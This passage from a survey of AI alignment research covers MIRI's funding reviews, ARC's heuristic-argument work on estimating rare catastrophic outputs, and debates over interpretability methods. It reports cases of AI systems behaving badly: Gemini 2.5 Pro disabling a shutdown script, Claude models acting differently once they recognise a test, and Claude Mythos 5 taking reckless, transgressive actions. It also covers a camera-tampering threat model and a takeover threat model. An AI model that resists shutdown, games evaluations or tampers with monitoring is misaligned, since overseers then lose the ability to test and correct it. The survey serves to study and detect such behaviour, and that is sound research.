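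Open Philanthropy sent each of the first four papers to two of its technical advisers, drawn from Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. It also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. The fifth result was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential. Only Christiano and the programme officer Daniel Dewey reviewed it, after hearing a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and its relevance to safety.

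The reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on self-reference in a proof assistant, which its outside reviewer considered technically impressive. Reviews of a draft by Vanessa Kosoy on approximation algorithms were very mixed. The advisers thought the results as a whole were about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision.

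Most advisers did not think that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for reducing the risks from AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, all the leading systems are based on deep learning, so that scenario now looks like the relevant one.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant so far. Open Philanthropy had decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It wanted to support unusual approaches and recognize MIRI's early work drawing attention to alignment. It was also unsure of its own assessment, partly because Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, was the most optimistic of the advisers.

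MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. If so, the lukewarm reviews were weak evidence about the research, but outsiders also had no practical way to tell success from failure. That is a serious problem for an agenda that produces no results about its target.

The 2017 grant was much larger, at $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) attributes the increase largely to a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher interested in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not found anyone else with comparable credentials who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's research. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large grant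 to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

The review made Open Philanthropy more confident that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". But most of its advisers' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical, and it mentioned no new link between logical induction and the safety of real systems in its explanation. In 2016 it had expected to stop funding MIRI within two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records another $2,652,500 over two years, although Open Philanthropy saw the basic arguments for and against much as before.

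### MIRI's change of course

MIRI had already begun to broaden its research in May 2016, when it announced a second agenda based on machine learning. It later reported that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past alignment efforts had failed and knew of no new direction promising enough to become the organization's focus. In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought the field was very unlikely to solve alignment in time. It now argues for an international agreement to halt the development of AI systems smarter than humans.

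Researchers outside MIRI have continued to work on agent foundations. In 2025 Wentworth was working with David Lorell on *natural latents*, a mathematical account of when two agents with different internal models arrive at the same concepts. Kosoy was developing a theory of agents based on computational learning theory, which studies how much data and computation a learner needs. Abram Demski, who had long worked on these questions at MIRI, was still studying how an agent can trust a successor that reasons differently.

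## The Alignment Research Center's work on heuristic arguments

Garrabrant and colleagues showed how a reasoner can hold sensible beliefs about mathematical statements it has not yet proved, but their theory does not help predict what a particular AI system will do. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, hopes to make such predictions with another kind of reasoning short of proof. Its researchers want to use a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to calculate how often the network will do something dangerous, even if the behaviour is too rare to appear in tests.

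### The presumption of independence

A *heuristic argument* supports an estimate without proving it, so a later argument can overturn the estimate. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, examine a rule that many such arguments share, which is to treat two quantities as independent until we notice a connection between them, and then to correct the estimate.

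Suppose we want to estimate how many pairs of twin primes, n and n + 2, there are with n below one million. Near n, about one number in log n is prime. If the primality of n + 2 were independent of that of n, a share of 1/(log n)² of all numbers would start a pair, which gives a total of

$$\int_2^{10^6}\frac{dx}{(\log x)^2}\approx 6247.$$

But the two are connected, because n + 2 is odd whenever n is. Two independent numbers are both odd with probability 1/4, whereas n and n + 2 are both odd with probability 1/2, so we should double the estimate to 12,494. Divisibility by 3 has the opposite effect. Two independent numbers both avoid it with probability 4/9, but n and n + 2 do so only if n leaves remainder 2, which has probability 1/3. This multiplies the estimate by 3/4 and brings it down to 9,370. Every odd prime p contributes a factor of

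$$\frac{1-2/p}{(1-1/p)^2},$$

and with all of them the estimate is 8,248. The true number is 8,169.

The same reasoning applies to circuits. Suppose a circuit outputs "true" when both "a or b" and "a or c" hold, and each input is true half the time. Each condition holds with probability 3/4, so the presumption of independence gives 9/16. Once we notice that both conditions use a, we can correct this to 5/8. A neural network is a much larger circuit with many more shared parts.

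Christiano and colleagues asked for a general algorithm, a *heuristic estimator*, that takes a quantity and a set of heuristic arguments and returns an estimate of the quantity. Their main open problem was to find one that accepts valid arguments but not spurious ones. The twin primes show why this is hard. Correcting the estimate of how many there are for the prime 2 alone relies only on a true fact, but gives a less accurate answer than making no correction.

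### From estimates to safer training

ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains how good estimates could make training safer. Developers would build a detector C that outputs 1 if a model's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. They would then search for a distribution D of inputs on which the model M causes as many catastrophes as possible, while training M to cause fewer. Both steps require an estimate of

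$$\mathbb E_{x\sim D}\bigl[C(M(x))\bigr],$$

the probability of a catastrophe. ARC calls this problem *low-probability estimation* when the probability is very small.

The obvious way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe is to run the model on random inputs and count the catastrophes. If the probability is 10⁻¹⁸, this takes about 10¹⁸ runs. But suppose someone discovers that a catastrophe happens exactly when three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. Then about three million runs are enough to estimate the three probabilities, and multiplying them gives the answer.

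A second application, *mechanistic anomaly detection*, is for cases in which the model fools the detector. For example, an AI system might guard a diamond while a camera films it. Normally the picture shows a diamond because the diamond is there. If the system tampers with the camera, the picture looks the same for a different reason. A method that could explain the normal pictures might reveal that this explanation does not cover the new one.

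ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, goes through the steps that the whole plan needs. They are in very different states:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Estimate the average output of wide networks with random weights more cheaply than by sampling | Theorem, for any fixed depth and on average over the weights |
| Match sampling on every kind of network, given a short explanation of the network's structure | Conjecture, though not a fully formal one |
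| Find that explanation during training | Conjecture, with no non-trivial case that ARC fully understands |
| Handle real inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot | Hope, with little concrete work so far |
| Define which outcomes are good or catastrophic | Hope, and in the researcher's view the most neglected part |
| Detect good results that came about for the wrong reasons | Hope, which nobody has turned into a precise conjecture |

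The third step faces something close to a barrier result. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn anything from the code beyond what the program does. If someone scrambled a network in this way, ARC could not find its structure in the finished weights. ARC therefore plans to follow the training process and record each piece of structure as it forms. If this takes as much computation as the training itself, the total doubles, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

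### Rare outputs in language models

An early experiment, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), used a rare token (a word or part of a word) as a simple stand-in for a catastrophe. The task was to estimate how often a language model would output that token next, given a distribution of input texts. With n samples, a token much rarer than 1 in n almost never appears, so sampling cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

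The study compared two kinds of method with naive sampling. *Importance sampling* draws inputs from a distribution that makes the token more common, then corrects for the change. *Activation extrapolation* fits a distribution to values inside the model and uses it to estimate cases that did not appear in the samples. One version applied the presumption of independence to the logits, the scores used to choose the model's next token.

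ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* reports that importance sampling and extrapolation both beat naive sampling. Importance sampling did better than the extrapolation methods, which are closest to ARC's theory. ARC continued because importance sampling has to find at least some inputs that produce the behaviour. If a model misbehaves only on inputs that are practically impossible to find, extrapolation might still work.

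In July 2026, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* addressed the same task for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Its estimator breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, an event of probability 10⁻⁹ can be split into nine stages, each with probability 1/10 given the one before. By then ARC itself had moved to simpler networks with random weights, as Jacob Hilton, its vice-president of research, explained in the talk *Low probability estimation*.

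### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC gave itself a clearer standard. Its *matching sampling principle* states that for every network architecture there is an estimator G that does at least as well as sampling in the same time. For any weights θ, there must be an explanation π, not much longer than θ itself, with which G satisfies

$$\bigl(G(\theta,\pi,\varepsilon)-\mathbb E_x[M_\theta(x)]\bigr)^2\le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)]$$

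in about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples. As it stands, the condition is too easy to meet, because π could simply contain the answer. In its final version, ARC therefore gives the network a second input and requires G to be accurate on average over random choices of it, so that one short explanation has to answer many questions.

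G must also be *mechanistic*, which roughly means that it never extrapolates from the cases it has examined to those it hasn't. Suppose a network has 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the explanation suggests only that its average output is 0. G then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but G should return 100/2ⁿ until it gets an explanation of why the output is always 1. This requirement makes more sense for a model that may behave well only while someone is testing it than for an ordinary program, where it seems perverse.

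ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will far outperform sampling on trained networks, because trained networks have a lot of structure to exploit. The principle does not imply this, but it does make progress measurable, which ARC admits its earlier goals did not.

ARC's first successes were on random problems with nothing to explain. It found mechanistic methods that compete with sampling for estimating how often random logical formulas are true, and for estimating the permanent of a matrix whose entries are randomly 1 or −1. The main result appeared in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network that alternates between multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and replacing negative entries with zero. The task is to estimate the network's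 average output when the inputs are independent standard normal numbers.

The method, *cumulant propagation*, never runs the network. It starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. If the numbers entering a layer have covariance matrix Σ, multiplying them by the weight matrix W changes this to WΣWᵀ. If one of the resulting numbers is roughly normal with mean 0 and variance σ², its average after negative values become zero is

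$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

The numbers are not exactly normal after the first layer, so more accurate versions also track third and higher *cumulants*, which measure skewness and other departures from a normal distribution.

For a network of width n and fixed depth, sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an error of about ε. ARC's best algorithm needs time proportional to n/ε², so it is faster once the network is wide enough. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports experiments at width 256 with four hidden layers. Given the same amount of computation, the best algorithms were more accurate than sampling across seven orders of magnitude, and they sometimes matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. They also worked for rare events, sometimes estimating probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30% while using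 no more computation than N samples would take. In practice they often ran slower than sampling, because ARC had not optimized the code.

ARC also trained a small network to imitate another by minimizing the estimated difference between them. This worked, though no better than ordinary training.

ARC compares the result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, with each step of training as the inductive step. But the base case alone implies nothing about trained networks. Until someone finds the inductive step, estimating the output of random networks is closer to a proxy task than to an intermediate statement.

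### A public contest

In May 2026, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited others to improve on ARC's algorithms. The challenge allowed any method, but ARC said it strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling entirely. It also warned that its own methods broke down as networks got deeper.

Phase 1 used networks of width 256 with 32 layers. Contrary to ARC's expectation, the best methods tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. One team reported in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* that its sampler scored 23 times better than the formula-based estimator it had started with. Poor implementation does not fully explain the weaker results of formula-based methods. In *Predicting a network without running*, jamesrahenry describes a test in which a team replaced every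 approximation in the standard formula method with the exact value. Even this version would only have come about fifth.

The organizers then made the networks wider and shallower, with width 1,024 and 16 layers, and said they wanted to make cumulant propagation more competitive. This time it did much better. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo published the method behind an entry that was in about tenth place in September. The method tracked third cumulants and part of the fourth, and its score was about 200 times better than the score 504aldo measured for the sampling methods that had won Phase 1. Claude wrote all the code under 504aldo's direction.

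Neither outcome settles whether the matching sampling principle is true, because the principle is that a suitable algorithm exists, and a contest can only compare algorithms people have found. Phase 2 was also a weak test of ARC's forecast, because the organizers had chosen its dimensions to help one side. The two phases do show where current methods work. In jamesrahenry's measurements, formulas beat sampling up to a depth of about 24 layers at width 64, and up to more than 48 layers at width 1,024. That fits ARC's theorem, which guarantees success only when the width is large for a given depth.

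### Trained networks

The results for trained networks are much weaker. In January 2026 ARC released a collection of tiny trained networks, described in *AlgZoo*, as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand neural networks completely. The networks ARC studied most find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

The smallest network has 10 parameters and handles lists of two numbers. ARC proved from the signs and sizes of the weights that the network can fail only when the two numbers are almost equal, and calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to estimate that rate as accurately. The next network has 32 parameters, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in its weights to estimate its accuracy about as efficiently as sampling does.

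The third network has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons do. Several track the largest number so far, excluding one position, which helps the network find the second-largest. ARC could not use this knowledge to estimate the network's accuracy well, and said that matching sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough.

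Later in 2026, Christiano published *Returning to ARC*, an essay about why he had come back as executive director. Leading models have trillions of parameters, but he wrote in the comments that ARC could not fully explain even the simplest networks. A commenter replied that they had calculated the 432-parameter network's accuracy exactly from its weights, but had not made the code public. The reported value, 0.953019, matches the commenter's sampling estimate to all six decimal places. A sampling estimate would need more than a hundred billion independent samples to be that precise, so both figures probably come from the same samples.

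ARC has also studied networks with two layers of weights in which only the second is trained. It reported substantial progress but no solution. Cumulant propagation is not enough for these networks, because training can make the high-order cumulants it leaves out more important than those it tracks.

### Objections to the agenda

David Matolcsi worked at ARC as a theorist for a little over a year and explained in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he became sceptical. In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, he recalls basic questions from outsiders that he could not answer. They asked what would happen if the AI system built a second robot to tamper with the cameras, what kind of mathematical object a heuristic argument is and when it has explained a behaviour, and whether it isn't clearly impossible to explain everything a model does. Matolcsi does not consider these fine details, because outsiders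 usually raised such questions within minutes.

ARC recommended his posts to its readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. One person at ARC replied that the best case for the research does not depend on the full plan, because a theory of heuristic arguments that works for neural networks would very likely be useful for something. That may be true, but it defends the work as untargeted theory, not as a route to alignment. ARC has since answered one of the questions better. It now counts something as an explanation of a trained model if it yields a mechanistic estimate of the model's performance, and it judges the explanation by comparing that estimate with sampling. In *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, another former critic, who had spent about three months at ARC, partly retracted earlier objections.

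Commenters on Christiano's essay raised a different problem, which is that even a perfect explanation of a model would not show which of its computations matter. Whether an action is aligned depends on what people wanted, what they knew and what happens afterwards, and none of this is in the weights. Christiano proposes using the estimator to predict things people could observe, such as whether an incident would look terrible if someone investigated it. The estimated probability of this should rise when a model starts trying to take over, even though the estimator has no concept of "trying". Unlike in most interpretability work, researchers would not need to read the explanation themselves. But Christiano concedes that the method could miss a takeover so thorough that an investigation would find nothing, and that his ideas for such cases are far from complete.

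Christiano says the agenda rests on two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, a view that the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the "no-coincidence principle". Christiano thinks this is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was, and he gives this less than even odds. Overall, he puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He still thinks the work is worthwhile as a backup, because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

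If ARC's approach fails, Christiano thinks there is a significant probability that its researchers will find out within 6 to 12 months.

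## Interpretability as full understanding or as a practical tool

ARC hopes to calculate what a network will do without anyone having to read the explanation, but researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* usually want to read it. They try to recover the algorithms that training produced inside a neural network, as an engineer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI disagreed publicly about whether to keep aiming for full understanding or to apply partial understanding directly to safety problems.

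### Sparse autoencoders

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer. Each number is the output of an artificial neuron. Most neurons respond to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to understand the model by studying them one at a time. The usual explanation is *superposition*, meaning that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

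Two neurons can represent three concepts, for example, if only one concept is present at a time. Each concept gets an arrow of length 1 in the plane, with 120° between any two arrows. The dot product of a concept's arrow with the activations is 1 if that concept is present and −1/2 if one of the others is. Replacing negative results with zero therefore leaves a positive result only for the concept that is present. The network can distinguish all three concepts even though neither neuron stands for a single one.

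A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover such arrows. It turns a list of activations x into a much longer list a, whose entries are called *features*, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

$$a=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,a.$$

Here σ replaces small and negative values with zero. Training adjusts the two matrices to minimize

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\cdot(\text{number of nonzero entries of } a),$$

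so the SAE has to describe each activation accurately with only a few features. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label. They don't have to decide in advance which concepts to look for.

### Tracing a circuit

Features alone do not show how a model reaches its answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a way to follow the steps between them. Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information from one position in the text to another, and MLP layers, which process the information at each position. Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, trained a relative of the SAE called a *cross-layer transcoder* to imitate the MLP layers. Features at layer k help to reproduce the output of that layer and of every later one:

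$$\hat y^{\,\ell}=\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}W^{k\to\ell}\,a^{k}.$$

Substituting these features for the MLP layers gives a *replacement model*. In a test with an 18-layer network, it predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. To study a single prompt, the researchers add the remaining errors back in and copy the original's attention patterns. One feature's direct effect on another is then the first feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight. The researchers can graph these effects and remove the parts that barely influence the answer.

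*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote the answer "Austin". A direct path from Dallas to Austin also contributes.

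The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. They then replaced the Texas features with California features, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the original model used an intermediate step.

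They also found that the model planned ahead when writing poetry. Before it began the second line of a couplet, features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, and changing them changed that line's final word. They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined.

Ameisen and colleagues' method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Because the method copies the model's attention patterns, it cannot explain why the model moved information from one place to another. They call their approach "indirect" because the replacement model may reach the same answer as the original by different means.

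### DeepMind's negative results

SAEs lack an agreed standard of success, because nobody has a list of a model's true features to compare with the ones SAEs find. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore tested SAEs on a task that isn't itself about interpretability. The task was to use the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open model, to detect whether a user wanted help with something harmful.

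The baseline was a *linear probe*, which calculates a weighted sum of the activations and learns the weights from labelled examples. Smith and colleagues compared it with probes that could use only a few SAE features. They trained both on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, including new jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply) and harmless requests that looked dangerous. They expected the linear probe to pick up accidental patterns in the training data, and the probes using a few meaningful features to carry over better to the new prompts.

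The linear probe instead generalized better, scoring above 0.999 on the new prompts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features could, but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues then trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. Performance fell by 0.002 on prompts similar to the training data but by 0.048 on the new ones, so the SAE was discarding relevant information. Gemma may still have understandable parts. Its concept of harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few features, or the SAEs may have missed the right ones.

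SAEs did help expose a flaw in the data. A feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. Smith and colleagues corrected this before the main comparison, and the correction also helped the linear probe. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could detect such flaws about as well. In a wider set of probing tasks, SAEs gave no consistent advantage over good baselines.

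Smith and colleagues stopped giving priority to basic SAE research because their own experiment and parallel studies of probing, steering and making models forget information had all been disappointing. They did not think their experiment alone justified the change. They argued that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they outperform other methods. They kept SAEs as a tool for exploration.

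### The pragmatic position

On December 1, 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now choose a problem that matters for safety, find a proxy task they can test on current models, and start with the simplest method that might work.

They regret having spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations. A perfect reconstruction would have been very useful, but nobody knew how much a somewhat smaller error would help. Proxy tasks can test understanding more directly. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked colleagues who did not know the goal to discover it. Testing a prediction can also serve as a proxy task. For example, if a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations, removing that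 direction should make it comply with harmful requests.

Their main example comes from Anthropic, which found before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model's rate of misbehaviour in existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognizing tests. Jack Lindsey's team built a *steering vector*, a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

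The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. This supports the view that useful work doesn't require full understanding. However, the vector may also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the behaviour it seemed to reveal. The DeepMind team thinks this is unlikely here.

The example gives weaker support for choosing a proxy task in advance. Lindsey's team began by wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. They generally explore first and use objective tasks as a final check. Nanda's team accepts that this can work for people with excellent judgement and early access to new models, but recommends stricter limits for most researchers.

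Its rule for exploratory projects is to set a time limit in advance, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a proxy task that confirms the findings. If researchers cannot find one, they should move on. They may extend the limit once, by another fixed period. Work with slower feedback, such as designing new kinds of networks, can have longer limits.

This rule guards against spending years on a measure that turns out to mean little, as the team thinks happened with SAEs. But under the same rule, Wiles would have had to stop working on modularity long before his work produced results. The team admits that it may be giving up some breakthroughs.

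The simplest method sometimes does not involve a model's internals. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions were the cause. When they stated clearly that shutting down took priority, the model always complied.

### The ambitious position

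Four days later Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) as a personal reply. Gao compares testing a model from the outside to finding a software bug by printing messages while the program runs. Each experiment reveals little, and the overall picture can be misleading. A debugger shows the program's actual state and can expose several false assumptions at once. Gao expects full understanding to help most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example that a model is scheming or that it is really cooperative.

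The other argument is that if developers do not know why a safety method works, they cannot tell when it will stop working on future systems. Gao writes that many practical methods will certainly fail at some point, and that their users are only hoping the methods last long enough.

Gao agrees with Nanda's team that feedback is necessary, but thinks researchers can measure understanding itself. To test an explanation of a feature, they can use it to predict when the feature will be active, substitute the predictions for the real activations, and see whether the model still performs well. To test a circuit, they can disable everything outside it. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests. That leaves plenty of room for progress, but researchers must rely on weaker tests to compare methods today.

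Gao's main evidence comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, in which Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had few connections. This discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many neurons. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest part of the model that could still perform it. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall accuracy.

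One task is to close a string in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works in two steps:

1. An early layer computes two numbers for each token. One is positive for both kinds of quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second number to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

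A circuit for counting nested lists detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the signal. When they tried long lists, the model closed nested lists incorrectly, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure they had not yet seen is better evidence of understanding than a plausible label.

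However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match frontier models. They therefore trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with *bridges* that translate between the activations of the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second task.

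Gao's next goal is an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, which might teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. One commenter doubted that the final goal is achievable, because a model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind, and being sure of even one answer about it would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. The commenter added that if ambitious researchers settle for good but incomplete explanations, it is unclear how they differ from pragmatic ones.

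Another commenter defended the ambitious goal by pointing to a limit of practical tools. If developers use an internal warning signal to correct a model, they may teach it to hide the signal. A deeper understanding might let them fix the cause of the problem instead. This is a good reason to want a deeper understanding, though getting one remains just as hard.

### Results in 2026

The ambitious side has extended the work on sparse models. In July, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reported that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. This addresses a weakness Gao had acknowledged: randomly chosen connections were much harder to understand than those in the selected circuits. It does not reduce the compute the models require.

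*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. One copy of a language model turns an activation into text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Training optimizes the pair for accurate reconstruction, much as it does for an SAE. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. In a separate benchmark, AI agents with the tool were better than the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

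The descriptions are easy to read but hard to check. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given phrase, and that the model writing the text may invent thoughts. The training itself does not reward truthful explanations, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their audit findings with independent methods.

Interpretability has also become a regular part of Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes on its models' abilities and risks. For Claude Mythos Preview in April, an automated pipeline searched training transcripts for unusually strong SAE features related to deception, reward hacking and similar concepts, according to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the card. So although SAEs were worse than linear probes at detecting a known concept, they are now used to search for problems that nobody had specified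 exactly. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware that these actions were transgressive.

Such findings do not always tell developers how far to trust a model. In November, Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its behavioural tests. In 43% of transcripts, the internals indicated that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the system card contains little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment had at least provided an estimate of that effect.

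### A direct attack with a long horizon

If the goal is to understand a particular network, ambitious interpretability is mostly a direct approach. Researchers study the network itself, and a circuit that passes their tests is already part of the solution. They borrow tools from other fields, including *sparse coding*, the older technique behind SAEs, and Gao mentions singular learning theory as a possible source of ideas. But the agenda does not depend on proving a result in any of those fields.

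The work on sparse models is more indirect. Gao and colleagues study artificial models and hope to carry the results back to ordinary ones, either through bridges or because both contain similar circuits. The shared mistake with nested lists and the two bridge experiments support this hope for small models and simple tasks, but they do not prove that results carry over in general, as a transfer theorem would. Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

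For alignment, even complete understanding of a network is only an intermediate goal. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Chris Olah, a founder of the field who works at Anthropic, described his team's work on superposition as a foundation for later aims. The argument that those aims would help with safety is that people who understand a system can find and correct its faults. Nobody has proved this, and people could understand a system without knowing what they should want from it.

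Unlike agent foundations, though, ambitious interpretability has produced tools that developers use on current models. Gao and colleagues also propose a way to get results on frontier models before anyone fully understands one. They would train a sparse model to match a large one only on a narrow set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. This would take much less work than explaining the whole model, and developers could use the result as part of their case that the large model is safe.

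## Debate and singular learning theory, two imports from mathematics

Unlike ambitious interpretability, two other alignment agendas depend on theorems from another field. Debate is based on complexity theory, where researchers showed around 1990 how a weak computer can check the claims of a much stronger one. Singular learning theory uses algebraic geometry, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe applied to work out how models with redundant parameters learn. Both theories existed before anyone applied them to alignment. It is still unclear whether the complexity results carry over to human judges, and whether Watanabe's results carry over to networks trained by gradient descent.

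### How a weak verifier can check a strong prover

An interactive proof is a conversation between a powerful but untrusted *prover* and a weak *verifier*, which can choose its questions at random. The prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, but the verifier rejects a false one with high probability, whatever the prover replies.

Suppose the prover claims to know the sum of a polynomial g(x₁, …, xₙ) over all 2ⁿ ways of setting its variables to 0 or 1. The verifier can calculate g at any single point, but for n = 100 it could never add up all the terms. It asks instead for the polynomial

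$$g_1(t)=\sum_{x_2,\dots,x_n\in\{0,1\}} g(t,x_2,\dots,x_n),$$

which has one variable and is short enough to write down. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) equals the claimed sum. It then picks a random number r and asks the prover to justify the value g₁(r), which is a sum over one variable fewer, in the same way.

A prover that lied about the total must also send a false g₁, because the true one would fail the check. Two different polynomials of degree k agree at no more than k points. If the verifier picks r from a billion values, the prover's next claim is therefore almost certainly false too. After n rounds, the only claim left is about g at a single point, which the verifier can check itself. With 100 variables and degree 3, a lie goes unnoticed with probability at most 300 in a billion. Adi Shamir extended this method to every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial memory,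 which proved IP = PSPACE.

The method works only because g also has values at numbers other than 0 and 1. A person can say whether a clause in a contract is misleading, but that judgement has no polynomial behind it that a verifier could evaluate at a random number. Complexity theorists would model the person as an oracle, a black box that a computation can consult. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that consult an oracle.

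### Two AI systems before a human judge

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed using two competing provers. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human decides who gave the most useful true information, and one side's win is the other's loss. Developers would train both by self-play, as DeepMind trained AlphaZero to play Go.

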